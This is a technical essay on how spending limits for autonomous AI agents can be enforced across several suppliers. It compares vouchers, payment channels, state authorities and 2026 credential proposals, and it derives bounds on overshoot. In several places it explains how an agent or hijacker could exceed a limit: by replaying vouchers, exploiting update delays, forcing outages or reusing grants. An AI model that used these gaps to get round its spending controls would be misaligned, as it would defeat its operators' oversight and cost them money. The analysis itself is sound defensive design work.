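It takes two points to determine a line. Suppose a₀ is 7 and a₁ is 3. The first message has x = 2 and reveals y = 13. A second message in the same period has x = 5 and reveals y = 22. Anyone who sees both can calculate the slope, (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and then the secret, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. With the secret, that person can expel the sender and, depending on the system, claim the deposit. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic modulo a prime. To allow 25 messages in a period, the system gives each of the 25 message slots its own line.

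This works well in a messaging network where everyone receives every message, because the second message exposes its sender almost immediately. But three isolated suppliers would each have one point and learn nothing until they compared records.

### Payment channels

A payment channel also uses signed messages about a changing total, but the supplier holds the latest one. The agent's owner locks up a deposit that only one named supplier can draw on, for instance in a blockchain contract. With each purchase, the agent signs a message with the new cumulative amount. The supplier submits only the newest message, once, at the end.

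Suppose the owner locks $10,000 for C, and the agent places three orders of $2,000 each. The agent signs messages for the running totals of $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000. C submits the last message and receives $6,000, and the remaining $4,000 returns to the owner. The contract pays only once and never more than the deposit, so C cannot collect $12,000 by submitting all three messages.

Because each message states the cumulative amount, a duplicate doesn't change the total, and the agent can safely resend a message after a timeout. If the message for $4,000 gets lost, the one for $6,000 includes it. If C submits the message for $4,000 instead of the one for $6,000, it receives less. The amount therefore serves as a sequence number. In a one-way channel, the supplier holds the record and profits from showing the newest one, whereas an agent holding a state voucher profits from showing an old one.

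The agent gains nothing by showing C's messages to D, since D can't collect from C's deposit. It needs three channels to buy from C, D and E. If the total limit is $10,000, the owner might lock $4,000 for C and $3,000 each for D and E. This divides the limit into quota slices, with the same risk that one runs out while another has money left. Locking $10,000 for each supplier would avoid that risk but allow the agent to spend $30,000. An issuer who wants one deposit to serve several contracts needs a shared counter like the one in *ERC-8312*.

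The supplier has to submit its last message before the channel expires, because afterwards the owner can reclaim the deposit. One side also has to go first with each purchase. If C ships before it receives the new message, it can lose the value of one order, and if the agent signs first, it can pay for one order that C never ships. Small purchases keep this risk low, so channels suit services that charge a fraction of a cent per request.

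If payments can flow in both directions, an old message may again favour the party that holds it. If C has been paid $6,000 and later refunds $1,000, for example, C would prefer the older message. The Lightning Network, which Poon and Dryja designed for Bitcoin, handles such cases with a penalty: if one side submits an outdated state, the other can claim all the money in the channel. But the other side has to notice the attempt before a deadline, so someone must keep watching for it.

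### Hiding the balance

An ordinary voucher reveals more to each supplier than it needs to know. C learns that the agent has $10,000 left, which could weaken the agent's position in a negotiation, and the chain of signatures shows which suppliers the agent had used before. Madhira raises the same concern about credentials, since a supplier checking that an amount is within a limit doesn't need to see the company's wider budget. He suggests zero-knowledge proofs as an option, but the enforcer must still be able to verify every fact that its decision depends on, and must refuse if the proof hides one of them.

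With such a proof, the agent could show C that a recognised enforcer has signed a balance of at least $2,000, without revealing the balance or the signer. But the proof would still be valid after the agent had spent the money, because voucher 20 would still carry B's valid signature on a balance of $10,000. A proof about voucher 20 doesn't show whether a voucher 21 exists. With credit tokens, the proof hides the balance, and the database of nullifiers shows whether the token is still unspent.

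*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a small proof of concept for authorizing agents with zero-knowledge proofs. The agent sends a gateway its public identifier, a hash of its planned actions, a single-use number and a timestamp. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the agent knows the secret behind the identifier, that the plan matches the hash, and that the agent's private attributes satisfy a fixed policy.

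Verification took an average of 309.4 milliseconds over 20 runs on a desktop computer. Creating the proof took 352 milliseconds, after 62 milliseconds of preparation. These times include starting Node.js for each command, so a service that runs continuously should be faster. The prototype used a single small policy, so the figures are a rough guide to how long one check takes. A third of a second matters little for a $2,000 order, but it would slow down an agent that makes thousands of small requests.

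The prototype proves that one request meets the policy but keeps no running total. A developer could add the remaining balance as a private attribute, but an outdated balance would satisfy the policy just as well as the current one. The proof also cannot establish that the agent carries out the plan the gateway approved.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández keep protection against replay outside the proof. The gateway accepts a request only if

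the proof is valid, and the single-use number is not in N, and the timestamp is within the permitted period,

where N is the gateway's list of numbers already used. Because the proof covers the number and the timestamp, an attacker cannot attach new ones to an old proof. But the list belongs to one gateway. If C, D and E each ran their own gateway with a separate list and accepted the same proofs, the agent could send one proof to all three, and each would find the number unused.

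## How stale information turns into overspending

A copy of the running total can carry a valid signature and still be out of date. An enforcer that relies on it may allow orders that take spending over the limit. The possible overshoot depends on how old the copy can get and how fast the agent can spend in the meantime.

### Four faults with similar symptoms

In a replay, someone presents an old record although a newer one exists, as with the copied vouchers in the previous section. An enforcer can detect this from the sequence number only if it has seen a newer record, and from the timestamp only once the record is older than the freshness window.

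In a rollback, the state authority itself returns to an earlier state. Suppose its database fails on Wednesday after 23 orders, worth $46,000, and an operator restores Tuesday's backup, which contains only 15 orders, worth $30,000. The agent regains $16,000 of its limit that it has already spent. The restored authority signs the old total with the current time, so checking the timestamp doesn't reveal the error, and an online query returns the same wrong total. An enforcer that received record 23 in the morning and record 15 in the afternoon can detect the fault, but only until the new record numbers pass 23. A restored authority should therefore collect the enforcers' records of the missing orders before it signs anything.

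A genuine record can also be out of date. Suppose the state authority signs a total of $40,000 at 10:00, and by 10:04 other suppliers have allowed four more orders. An enforcer with the 10:00 copy calculates that $10,000 is left, when only $2,000 is. It has no newer record to compare with its copy, so the sequence number doesn't reveal the problem. The timestamp shows that the copy is four minutes old, but not how much the others have spent since. Querying the state authority returns the current total, but that total can also go out of date immediately unless the authority reserves the money in the same step.

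If the enforcer's clock disagrees with the clock used to timestamp a record, the enforcer miscalculates the record's age. If its clock is three minutes behind, a seven-minute-old record appears to be four minutes old and passes a five-minute age limit. The enforcer can avoid comparing clocks by sending a fresh random number with its query. A signed reply containing that number must have been created after the query was sent, so its age can't exceed the time since then, which the enforcer can measure on its own clock.

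| Fault | Sequence number | Timestamp | Online query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record replayed | Detects it if the enforcer has seen a newer record | Detects it only after Δt | Detects it |
| State authority restored to an earlier state | Detects it if the enforcer remembers a higher number | Misses it | Misses it |
| True record out of date | Misses it | Shows the age but not the missing spending | Returns the current total |
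| Clocks disagree | Works, but does not measure age | Gives the wrong age | Works if the reply contains the enforcer's random number |

Madhira wants each industry to set the precision of voucher timestamps and to use UTC or an equally unambiguous format. This prevents confusion over time zones but does not correct a slow clock. If clocks can differ by up to ε, a record that passes the test may be as old as Δt + ε.

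### Deriving the overshoot

Let n enforcers share a spending limit L. Each approves at most r dollars of spending a minute, records its own spending immediately, and receives updates on the others' spending within Δt. It approves an order only if its recorded total, including that order, is at most L.

Consider the last order that any of them allows. The enforcer that allows it knows all its own spending and everything the others spent at least Δt ago. It can be missing only what the other n − 1 enforcers have spent since then, which is at most (n − 1) × r × Δt. The total it knows is at most L, and no order follows, so

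overshoot ≤ (n − 1) × r × Δt.

With five enforcers, $2,000 a minute and a delay of five minutes, the bound is 4 × $2,000 × 5 = $40,000 on a limit of $50,000. An agent can reach it by placing one $2,000 order a minute with each of the five suppliers:

| Minute | Total each enforcer knows before its next order | True total after the five requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $50,000 |
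| 6 | $28,000 | $70,000 |
| 8 | $48,000 | $90,000 |
| 9 | $58,000 | $90,000, because all five refuse |

The rate limit has to hold over every period of length Δt. A token bucket with capacity B also allows a burst, which raises the bound to (n − 1) × (B + r × Δt). With a $10,000 bucket at each enforcer, the possible overshoot doubles to $80,000.

Without a rate limit, shortening the delay does not help. If each supplier can approve 25 orders in a second, even a two-second delay lets the five of them spend $250,000. They stop there only because each counts its own orders immediately. If they also relied on a delayed central record for their own spending, nothing would stop them during the delay, and no Δt above zero would limit the total. Madhira's freshness window limits only the age of a record, so an industry that specified Δt without a rate would not limit the amount at risk.

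To keep the true total within L, the enforcers can stop at a lower threshold,

L′ = L − (n − 1) × r × Δt.

In the example, L′ is $10,000. This is safe but wasteful, because even an agent that buys slowly has to stop at $10,000 for the week. Five quota slices of $10,000 would give the same protection and let the agent spend the full $50,000. A shared but delayed total works better when the delay is short. With a one-minute delay, the possible overshoot is $8,000, so any supplier could use as much as $42,000. A shorter delay would not reduce the overshoot further, because each of the other four suppliers can still have one unseen order of $2,000.

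*When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device* (Sarkar, 2026) simulates the same problem with advertising budgets. Fifty devices ran auctions for 36 campaigns, and each device knew its own spending plus a central total that it received at intervals. The budgets were a twentieth of what the campaigns would have spent without them, so demand stayed high after the money ran out. With no delay, the overspend was 0.5% of the combined budgets. It rose to 18% when updates came every time step (a hundredth of the simulated day), 190% when they came every five steps, and 1,669% when they came every 50. When budgets were half of unrestricted spending, the overspend with updates every 50 steps was still 107%.

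In another test, each device refused any sale that the visible budget could not cover. This eliminated the overspend when there was no delay, but a one-step delay still led to a 12% overspend because the devices could not see each other's sales. Spreading the same demand over more devices also increased the overspend, from 13% with ten devices to 20% with 200.

Sarkar also derives a bound on the expected overspend. For a single budget, it is p × (1 + A × Δ), where p is the highest price of a sale, A is the average number of opportunities per time step, and Δ is the time between updates. The 1 accounts for the sale that crosses the limit. This bound again requires a cap on the spending rate, here p × A. It also assumes that opportunities arrive at random, an assumption a hijacked agent can easily violate. The simulation used abstract units and no real billing records, so its percentages illustrate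 the effect but do not predict losses elsewhere.

### Delayed billing data and spending caps

An operator who limits what an agent spends on cloud services or language models may have to rely on the provider's record of use. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs usually appear within a day but can take longer. Google Cloud therefore bases its caps on faster estimates where it has them. For other services, the cap takes effect only after the usual reporting delay. If that delay is a day, an agent spending $2 a minute could spend another $2,880 before the cap stops it.

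IT Brief UK reports that Google intends its caps on AI services to work within minutes. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about ten minutes for project caps on the Gemini API, which gives software access to Google's language models. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes an alert from a hard limit and states that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit.

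| Control | At the set amount | Delay | Who pays for the overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud spend cap | Blocks new requests but finishes those in progress | No fixed time given | The customer |
| Gemini API project cap | Limits the project's monthly spending | About ten minutes | The customer |
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification while use continues | Does not apply | Does not apply |
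| OpenAI hard limit | Rejects requests with an error | Described only as not instantaneous | Not stated |

OpenAI's earlier terms were clearer about who pays. In the forum thread *Monthly set payment limit being exceeded*, started by elektra, another participant quoted a page that warned of delays and made the customer responsible for any overage.

When a single provider keeps the record and enforces the cap, the overshoot is roughly the agent's spending rate times the delay, plus the cost of requests in progress. An agent that spends at most $3 a minute can spend another $30 in ten minutes, so an operator with a real limit of $600 should set the cap at $570 or a little less. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below their real limit. At $40 a minute, however, the margin would have to be $400. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*,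 one user complained of reaching €1,006.55 on a €600 limit. Nobody has verified the complaint, and a ten-minute delay would explain the excess only if the spending rate had been about €40 a minute.

Google Cloud estimates spending at list prices, without discounts, so a cap can also stop work too early. For a customer with a 20% discount, a $1,000 cap would stop work at about $800 of actual spending. If the customer lifts the cap by hand, it does not trigger again that month unless the customer also raises the amount. Each cap covers one service in one project, and fixed charges for resources such as storage continue after it takes effect.

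### Permissions that change while an order waits

An enforcer may know the current total and still act on an outdated permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that the system approves under version 41 of the agent's authority and places in a queue. The system then reduces the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, which raises the version to 42. A worker that treats the queued order as approved would still send it. Shajari's enforcer compares the version numbers just before the order is sent, rejects the order because its version is outdated, and requires a complete new authorization.

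The system derives the agent's current authority from the policy, which nobody edited in this example, and from evidence that the agent can be trusted under present conditions. A market disruption can make that evidence inapplicable even if the agent has not changed. The version number rises only if the resulting authority changes, so irrelevant news does not invalidate waiting orders. The running total needs a separate check because, if every payment raised the version number, each payment would cancel all other waiting orders, even with plenty of room under the limit.

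The method works only if the enforcer controls the last step before the action takes effect and no change can occur between the comparison and that step. In Shajari's tests, a gateway in front of a simulated broker rejected outdated orders. The tests covered one trading setting and do not show how well the method works in other fields.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar check for agents that can operate the same software through windows, commands or scripts. The system rechecks the permission, the policy version and the state of the target just before an approved action takes effect. All 168 tests of this final check gave the outcome specified beforehand, which is evidence that the prototype follows its own rules.

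### Revocation while work is running

A delay in reporting a revocation can cause more overspending than a delay in reporting a payment. Each enforcer can count its own payments immediately, but none of the five can act on a revocation until it receives the message. With a delay of up to five minutes, the agent can spend up to n × r × Δt = $50,000 after the issuer has revoked its credential, if that much remains under the limit.

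Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares a credential to a cached copy of data, because the permission it records may have changed since it was issued. If enforcers accept a revoked credential until it expires, the number of unauthorized operations is at most the agent's speed times the credential's lifetime. With a one-minute lifetime, a person making one request a second could make 60 unauthorized requests, while software making 100 a second could make 6,000. If the credential instead needs renewal after k operations, at most k can follow the revocation, however fast the agent works.

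In Parakhin's simulation, a time-limited credential allowed 6,000 unauthorized operations, while one limited to 50 uses allowed 50. Sending the revocation to every agent immediately still allowed 500, because the message took five time steps to arrive. These results follow directly from the chosen settings, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't measure a working service.

The number of orders allowed before renewal also has to suit the size of the orders. Fifty orders of $2,000 come to $100,000, twice the weekly limit, while renewal after three orders would cap the loss at $6,000. If five enforcers kept separate counts for the same credential, the loss could reach $30,000. Parakhin's bound likewise applies to each credential separately, so several sub-agents with their own credentials can together exceed it.

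Work that an agent has already handed to another system is harder to stop. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and detects that the local process has exited. But a remote queue has already accepted a message from the task, so another worker can still turn an earlier reservation into a purchase. Deleting that worker would be too drastic if it also serves a second grant that is still valid.

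Their protocol starts with a cut, which retires the current version of the old grant so that no one can issue new authority under it. Each provider then sets up a fence, which checks each action before accepting it and rejects any that still depends on the retired version. The system must account for every action accepted before the fence and every message still travelling between providers, because two providers could both truthfully report empty queues while a message was on its way from one to the other. The shared worker may continue only after the system has tied its work to the second grant alone.

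There are three possible outcomes: no path remains for the old authority, a path is known to remain, or the result is indeterminate. Missing evidence counts as indeterminate, and a timeout never changes that to success. In the tests, a late action got through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that used a cut without a fence. It was rejected in two runs that used both a cut and a fence, in one after a restart, and in one with an outdated process. All 17 test outcomes matched those registered in advance, but no outside provider took part. The guarantee requires a complete list of the places where work can wait, and it does not cover providers that offer no reliable way to query or block old requests.

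Revoking an agent's access also cannot undo what the agent has already done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking access to a data source can block future reads, but information the agent has already stored needs separate controls on its use and release. A supplier may cancel a $2,000 order, but if an agent has released 120 records under a limit of 100, revocation cannot recall the extra 20 from their recipients.

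### When the state authority is unreachable

Madhira requires the enforcer to deny a request that is subject to a cumulative limit if it cannot reach the state authority, or if the available state is too old or cannot be verified. Any recovery happens outside that decision. Because the enforcer fails closed, an outage stops all purchases, including urgent ones.

An issuer can instead accept a known maximum overspend by giving each enforcer a small allowance q for outages. If the online total has already reached L, n enforcers can exceed it by at most n × q, which is $10,000 for five enforcers with $2,000 each. To keep the true total within $50,000, the issuer can stop online orders at $40,000 and reserve the remaining $10,000 for the allowances. Each allowance is then a quota slice that the enforcer uses only when it loses its connection.

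An enforcer should get a new allowance only after it has reported its offline orders and the state authority has counted them, and only if the total is still below the limit. If the enforcer got a new $2,000 allowance at every outage, someone who interrupted the connection ten times could obtain $20,000 from one supplier.

The issuer should set q by the full loss it can tolerate, which may be zero for disclosures that nobody can undo. A hijacker who can cut the connection can choose when an outage happens, and the enforcers would not learn that the issuer had revoked the credential. Suppose a two-hour outage would cost the factory $6,000 in lost production, and misuse would occur in one outage in 100. The $10,000 of allowances would then carry an expected loss of $100, so allowing some orders seems sensible, but that estimate does not account for a hijacker who causes the outage.

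Madhira proposes stricter checks for riskier actions. Low-risk actions would need only a stateless check, ordinary actions would draw on a local quota that is synchronized periodically, and high-risk actions would require a query to the state authority each time. Minor work could then continue during an outage, but the combined effect of the stateless actions must be small, because nothing tracks their total.

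### Who bears a loss within Δt

Madhira also proposes a way to assign responsibility when an enforcer's information was out of date. He treats the signed credential, the permitted state authority, the freshness window and the duty to keep audit records as an enforcement contract, and counts compliance with it as reasonable care.

| What happened | Presumed responsibility in Madhira's proposal |
|---|---|
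| The enforcer relied on a four-minute-old record with a five-minute window | The issuer's chosen arrangement or the state authority it appointed |
| It relied on a seven-minute-old record | The enforcer |
| It skipped the check or used an unapproved state authority | The enforcer |
| It kept no signed audit record | The enforcer |
| Someone stole the agent's credential or key | The issuer or the agent's owner |

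Madhira's proposal is not law, and he says the model cannot settle legal liability, which depends on contracts, terms and regulation. His table offers a presumption and lists the evidence for it, mainly the timestamp, the agreed Δt and the audit trail.

A slow clock can make a seven-minute-old record appear to be within the five-minute limit in the enforcer's audit trail, so the parties need to agree whose clock counts. The proposal also has no rule for dividing a loss that the breach only partly caused. In the five-supplier example, a seven-minute delay allows an overshoot of up to $56,000, of which $40,000 would have been possible within the permitted five minutes. A contract could charge the enforcers only for the other $16,000, or for the whole amount to discourage late checks.

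Within the window, a supplier profits from each extra sale and bears none of the presumed loss, so it has little reason to check more often than required. The industry profile sets Δt, so the issuer has to protect itself with a rate limit or a lower threshold. Google's customers are in a weaker position. Google keeps the record and enforces the cap, but the customer pays for overspending caused by the delay. Google Cloud's guide gives no maximum delay after which Google would pay instead.

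## Why standards often make these controls optional

To limit a total, an enforcer needs a record of past spending, and enforcers that share a limit need the same record. A standard for agent credentials can require every enforcer to support such limits or make that support optional. Madhira's proposal makes it optional and gives the clearest account of why.

### The core and the extension in Madhira's proposal

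The core, which every enforcer must implement, has four types of condition:

| Type | What the enforcer compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | A number in the request with a fixed bound | A settlement of at most $5,000 |
| Temporal window | The time of the request with a start and an end | Weekdays in April |
| Enumerated list | A value with an allowed or forbidden set | Payments only to vendors A, B and C |
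| String pattern | A name with fixed text or a simple wildcard | Only records that begin with "claims/" |

Madhira chose four simple types over a general policy language so that independent enforcers would reach the same decisions. He excluded regular expressions, a common notation for text patterns, because software packages interpret them differently and some patterns take extremely long to evaluate. An enforcer can check all four types using only the credential and the request.

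The cumulative limit is a separate, fifth type. It must contain a pointer to the state authority, and the issuer signs the limit and the pointer together, so an agent can't direct the enforcer to a counter that reads zero. A trust registry lists the state authorities that enforcers may accept. The enforcer first compares the order with the per-action ceiling, then checks with the state authority that the total would stay within the limit.

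The core vocabulary includes a field name for a total budget, which an issuer could easily misread. If the issuer set an ordinary numeric limit on that field, the enforcer would compare the limit with whatever figure the request context contained, and the core rules don't specify who must calculate that figure.

Madhira would introduce the standard in five phases:

1. The core and one credential format.
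2. Shared vocabularies, and a way for enforcers to publish what they support.
3. A second credential format and the first industry profiles.
4. Delegation and work by several agents.
5. Cumulative limits, quota slices and state vouchers.

The fifth phase stays optional until people have experience with the earlier layers. The four proposed levels of conformance testing cover evaluation, vocabulary, credential formats and delegation, so a supplier could pass all four without being able to enforce any cumulative limit.

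Madhira's three tiers of checking (a stateless check, a local quota or a query every time, depending on the risk) are hard to combine with the core's rule that every condition in a credential must pass. An enforcer can't skip a credential's cumulative limit for small orders. The issuer would need a separate credential for those orders, which would then not count toward the total.

The paper reports no implementation or measurements. Madhira wants a reference implementation, speed tests and a set of test cases before standardization. He puts the stateless core first because he thinks it offers the most interoperability with the least operational dependency.

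### The case for a core without memory

The main argument for a stateless core is that independent enforcers reach the same decision. Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, an Internet-Draft for another signed agent credential, takes this idea furthest. The draft's strictest part requires two parties that evaluate the same grant and transaction to produce byte-identical results, so anyone can check a decision later by repeating it. Kroehl therefore forbids the result from containing the server's time, a stored counter or an accumulated budget, arguing that a decision that depends on a counter can no longer be recomputed from the grant and the transaction alone.

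An auditor can still recompute the decision if the state record counts as an input. The stateless decision D(c, r, t, p) depends on the credential, request, time and policy. Adding a signed state record s, such as "24 orders, $48,000 spent", makes it D(c, r, t, p, s). Under a $50,000 limit, this decision allows a $2,000 order because $48,000 + $2,000 ≤ $50,000, and anyone with the same five inputs gets the same answer. Kroehl already accepts one input from history, since each result may include a hash of the previous result.

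As with a voucher, nothing in the record s proves that it was the latest one. If two enforcers used records of different ages and decided differently, an auditor could reproduce both decisions but would need the whole series of records to see which enforcer had used an outdated one. Adding s keeps decisions reproducible, but the enforcer must now obtain s before it can decide. Madhira's core has a milder form of this problem, because revocation status and the enforcer's local rules affect the decision but are not among the inputs he lists for his guarantee.

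Madhira's core needs a connection, even though a stateless check is also supposed to work without one. The enforcer must check for revocation at every request and consult a trust registry about the issuer. Kroehl likewise says it is inaccurate to call verification offline without qualification if the credential has a revocation address or a delegation chain.

Kroehl's draft also requires memory. Before accepting a credential, the supplier sends the agent a random number to sign, and the supplier must record every number already used. If it can't reach that list, it has to refuse the credential. A supplier can keep this list by itself, but a cumulative limit across suppliers requires several organisations to rely on the same figure. The practical distinction is therefore between private and shared records, and "stateless" loosely describes designs that need only private ones.

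Speed is a weaker reason to make these controls optional than it first appears. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which agents pass signed tokens along with the tasks they delegate. A Rust implementation checked a simple token in 0.049 milliseconds without calling an outside server. In ten runs with real language-model calls, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond query to a server that tracks cumulative use would add less than 4% to that total. The delay matters more when an agent makes thousands of small requests or when many agents wait for the same counter.

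Stateless checks also disclose less in one respect. A state authority learns from each query where the agent shops and how much it spends, and the supplier can infer from a refusal that the remaining budget is smaller than the order. The concern is modest if the issuer runs the state authority, because the issuer will see the invoices anyway, and the authority can answer yes or no without revealing the balance. But stateless decisions can also reveal a lot. Kroehl requires every decision record to contain the tested values and their limits in readable form, because nobody could repeat the decision without them. He acknowledges that this exposes transaction details to everyone who holds the record, and restricts who may receive it.

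The difficulty of testing is the strongest argument for making cumulative limits optional. Kroehl publishes 26 test cases, each with an input, an expected decision and an expected hash, and a second, separately written implementation reproduced all of them. Cumulative limits can have similar test cases if each includes the starting total. For example, with a starting total of $48,000, a $2,000 order should be allowed and the next order denied. But no file of inputs can show that two simultaneous orders won't both be checked against $48,000. Testing for that requires timed runs against a real database, and the result may not hold for another installation. Kroehl also finds fixed files unsuitable for testing his rules on delegation and revocation, but he keeps those rules in the draft.

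### What the CAP theorem rules out

The remaining argument concerns availability when networks fail, and it relies on the CAP theorem. Brewer proposed it as a conjecture in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002. It applies to a data object that several computers share over an asynchronous network, where the computers have no common clock and messages can take any length of time. No system of this kind can guarantee all of the following:

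- Consistency: all operations appear to take place one at a time, each at some instant between its request and its response, so a read returns the latest completed write.
- Availability: every request that reaches a working computer eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance: consistency and availability hold even if the network loses any number of messages between the computers.

The proof also applies to a spending limit. Suppose $2,000 remains, and the connection between suppliers C and D fails. C receives an order for $2,000 and correctly allows it. D then receives another order for $2,000. If C had sold nothing, D would have to allow this order. D has received no message from C since the failure, so it can't tell that C has sold anything. It therefore allows the order, and the total exceeds the limit by $2,000. D could instead wait to hear from C, but it may wait forever.

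The theorem implies that a choice is unavoidable during an outage, but not which option is better. A standard can require D to refuse, which protects the limit but interrupts the work. Elsewhere in their designs, Madhira's enforcer refuses if it cannot establish the issuer's standing, and Kroehl's normally refuses if it cannot establish whether the issuer has revoked the credential.

The CAP theorem also concerns a single, exact total. Quota slices avoid the conflict because they let an enforcer refuse an order even when money remains in other slices. All enforcers can then keep answering during an outage, and the total stays within the limit. The theorem is therefore a good reason for a standard not to require an exact shared total that works through every network failure, but the standard can still include cumulative limits.

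### The case for requiring a shared record

Schrock takes the opposite position and requires every credential in his draft to include a budget. He treats the credential and the shared record as inseparable, and calls a signed credential without the record "replayable budget metadata". A successful credential check returns "verified" and never "authorized", because a valid signature doesn't show how much money is left.

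Because Madhira requires all enforcers to share one database, his draft offers no protection across separate databases or offline. That limitation is reasonable for a company's own systems or a group of regular suppliers. But Madhira also wants to serve companies with no previous relationship, which are unlikely to have a common database when the agent places its first order.

An optional safeguard may also be missing where the risk is greatest. The supplier pays to support cumulative limits, while the issuer gets most of the benefit. Madhira warns that ceilings on single actions leave organisations exposed to large losses, particularly in financial services, yet his plan deals with this danger last.

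There is little evidence on how often operators decline optional safeguards. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to call tools. None of the servers had authentication. The protocol's authorization layer is optional, so the scan suggests that operators often leave optional safeguards out, but it did not cover spending limits.

### A core-only enforcer meets a cumulative limit

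Suppose supplier C implements only Madhira's core. The ordering agent's credential allows orders of up to $2,000 each during 2026, and no more than $50,000 in total per week. The agent has spent nothing this week and requests a part for $1,800.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature, issuer, recipient and the agent's key | Pass |
| Expiry and revocation | Pass |
| Permission to place orders | Pass |
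| $1,800 is at most $2,000 | Pass |
| The date is in 2026 | Pass |
| Weekly total of at most $50,000 | Unknown type, so deny |

C's enforcer would refuse an order for $5 in the same way. There is no overshoot, and the agent can't buy anything from C.

The refusal prevents the limit from disappearing unnoticed. The agent can't remove the condition, because the signature covers it, and a sub-agent's credential must keep every condition in its parent credential. Only the issuer can drop the limit, and it has a reason to do so if only C makes the part.

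Suppose the issuer signs a second credential for C without the weekly total. C now allows the $1,800 order however many times the agent repeats it. At one order a minute, the agent can place 28 orders with C, worth $50,400, in less than half an hour. The other suppliers still enforce the first credential, but their state authority doesn't count spending at C, so the agent can spend $50,000 with them and any amount with C.

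Madhira's second phase would help the issuer anticipate the problem by having each enforcer publish a signed description of the profiles it supports. An agent could then choose a supplier that enforces cumulative limits, if one exists, before it sends an order.

Kroehl lets the issuer mark a condition as not required. An enforcer that cannot evaluate a condition may ignore it if the issuer has marked it, but refuses the action if not. The issuer can therefore choose whether an enforcer that doesn't support a cumulative limit may ignore it or must block the work, but that enforcer cannot keep a running total in either case.

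### When the issuer keeps the count

The issuer can avoid this dilemma by keeping the running total itself and signing a small, short-lived grant for each order. To buy the part, the agent asks the issuer for $1,800. The issuer reserves that amount under the weekly limit in one indivisible step. It then signs a credential for an order of at most $1,800 from supplier C, with one exact order number, valid for five minutes. C can check these terms with the four core types. Because the issuer reserves the money before it signs, the week's grants add up to at most $50,000.

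The agent can still reuse the grant during its short lifetime, so C needs a list of the order numbers it has accepted. Most ordering systems already keep one.

Kroehl's draft offers an option to make a credential single-use. The supplier adds the credential's identifier to a list of used identifiers, shares the list among all its servers and rejects any later use. But each supplier keeps its own list, so if five suppliers accept the same single-use credential for $1,800 each, the agent can spend $9,000. To prevent this, each grant must name one supplier.

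The state has therefore moved to the issuer, which keeps the running total, and the suppliers, which keep the list of used grants. The issuer also handles as many requests as a central state authority would, since an agent that places 25 orders needs 25 grants. If the issuer's service fails, the agent can use only the grants it already holds. It could collect five grants of $2,000 in advance, but that ties up $10,000 until it uses them or the issuer can establish that they went unused. One grant of $10,000 for five orders wouldn't work, because a core-only enforcer can't count how many orders have used it.

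The arrangement still has advantages. Suppliers don't have to connect to a state authority or report to one before each sale. The organisation that wants the limit also runs the counter, so it doesn't depend on other companies to adopt the fifth phase. For an issuer whose agents are normally online, this is probably the most practical way to enforce a total with suppliers that support only the core.

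Kroehl cites a similar case from Singapore's governance framework for AI agents. At the company Terminal 3, a person issues the agent a credential with a ceiling amount before each cycle of work. The ceiling covers only that cycle, so any limit across cycles depends on whoever issues the next credential.

### Budgets in the Agent Identity Protocol and the Agent Authorization Envelope

Tokens in Prakash's protocol contain a budget, not a balance. In one of his examples, an orchestrating agent with a budget of $5.00 gives a research agent a budget of $0.50, and the research agent gives a sub-agent a budget of $0.10. No agent in the chain can raise the budget it received.

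Prakash defines each figure as a ceiling for one token. When an agent uses a token, the verifier checks that the declared budget is not negative but keeps no record of spending. The orchestrating agent could therefore sign 20 tokens of $0.50 each, $10 in total, and every one would pass. The last agent in a chain can add a signed report of the actual cost, $0.03 in the example, but the report is optional and by default nobody else confirms it. Prakash leaves the task of totaling the spending to the runtime, the software that runs the agents.

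He also tested the protocol against 600 attacks, including expired tokens, forged tokens and attempts to widen an agent's permissions, and it rejected all of them. None of them used several valid tokens to exceed a total, so the results don't show whether the protocol can enforce cumulative limits.

Kroehl's draft recommends three kinds of constraint: a maximum value per transaction, a list of permitted internet domains, and a maximum number of actions per period (a rate limit). If the rate limit is marked as required, a supplier must count the agent's actions or reject the credential. The draft's sample credential allows $500 per transaction and ten actions an hour for eight hours, which would cap spending at about $40,000 with one supplier. But the sample marks the rate limit as optional, so a supplier that can't count actions may ignore it. Suppliers that do count would each keep a separate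 count, so five of them could together allow about $200,000.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives another sample credential, which allows 20 actions an hour, twelve hours a day, for three months. An agent could use it to make about 22,000 payments, each at the maximum value. The rate limit and the maximum payment value together limit the total, but to an amount few issuers would choose.

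Kroehl acknowledges this gap in the draft. An agent whose transfers are capped at 1,000 each can get permission to transfer 1,000 repeatedly. Kroehl expects the surrounding system to prevent repeats with a fresh random number, a list of spent identifiers or an idempotency key. These measures stop repeats of one order but not new orders, so they cannot replace a running total. Kroehl leaves state such as running totals to a later version, once someone has deployed it and worked out how it fits with repeatable decisions.

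| Design | Limit in the credential | Who keeps the total |
|---|---|---|
| Madhira's core | Per action | Nobody |
| Madhira's extension | Cumulative | The state authority named in the credential |
| Prakash's protocol | Per token | The software that runs the agents |
| Kroehl's draft | Per transaction, with an optional rate limit | Suppliers may count actions, but nobody adds up amounts |
| Schrock's draft | Cumulative and mandatory | One database shared by all enforcers |

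### Budgets in payment mandates

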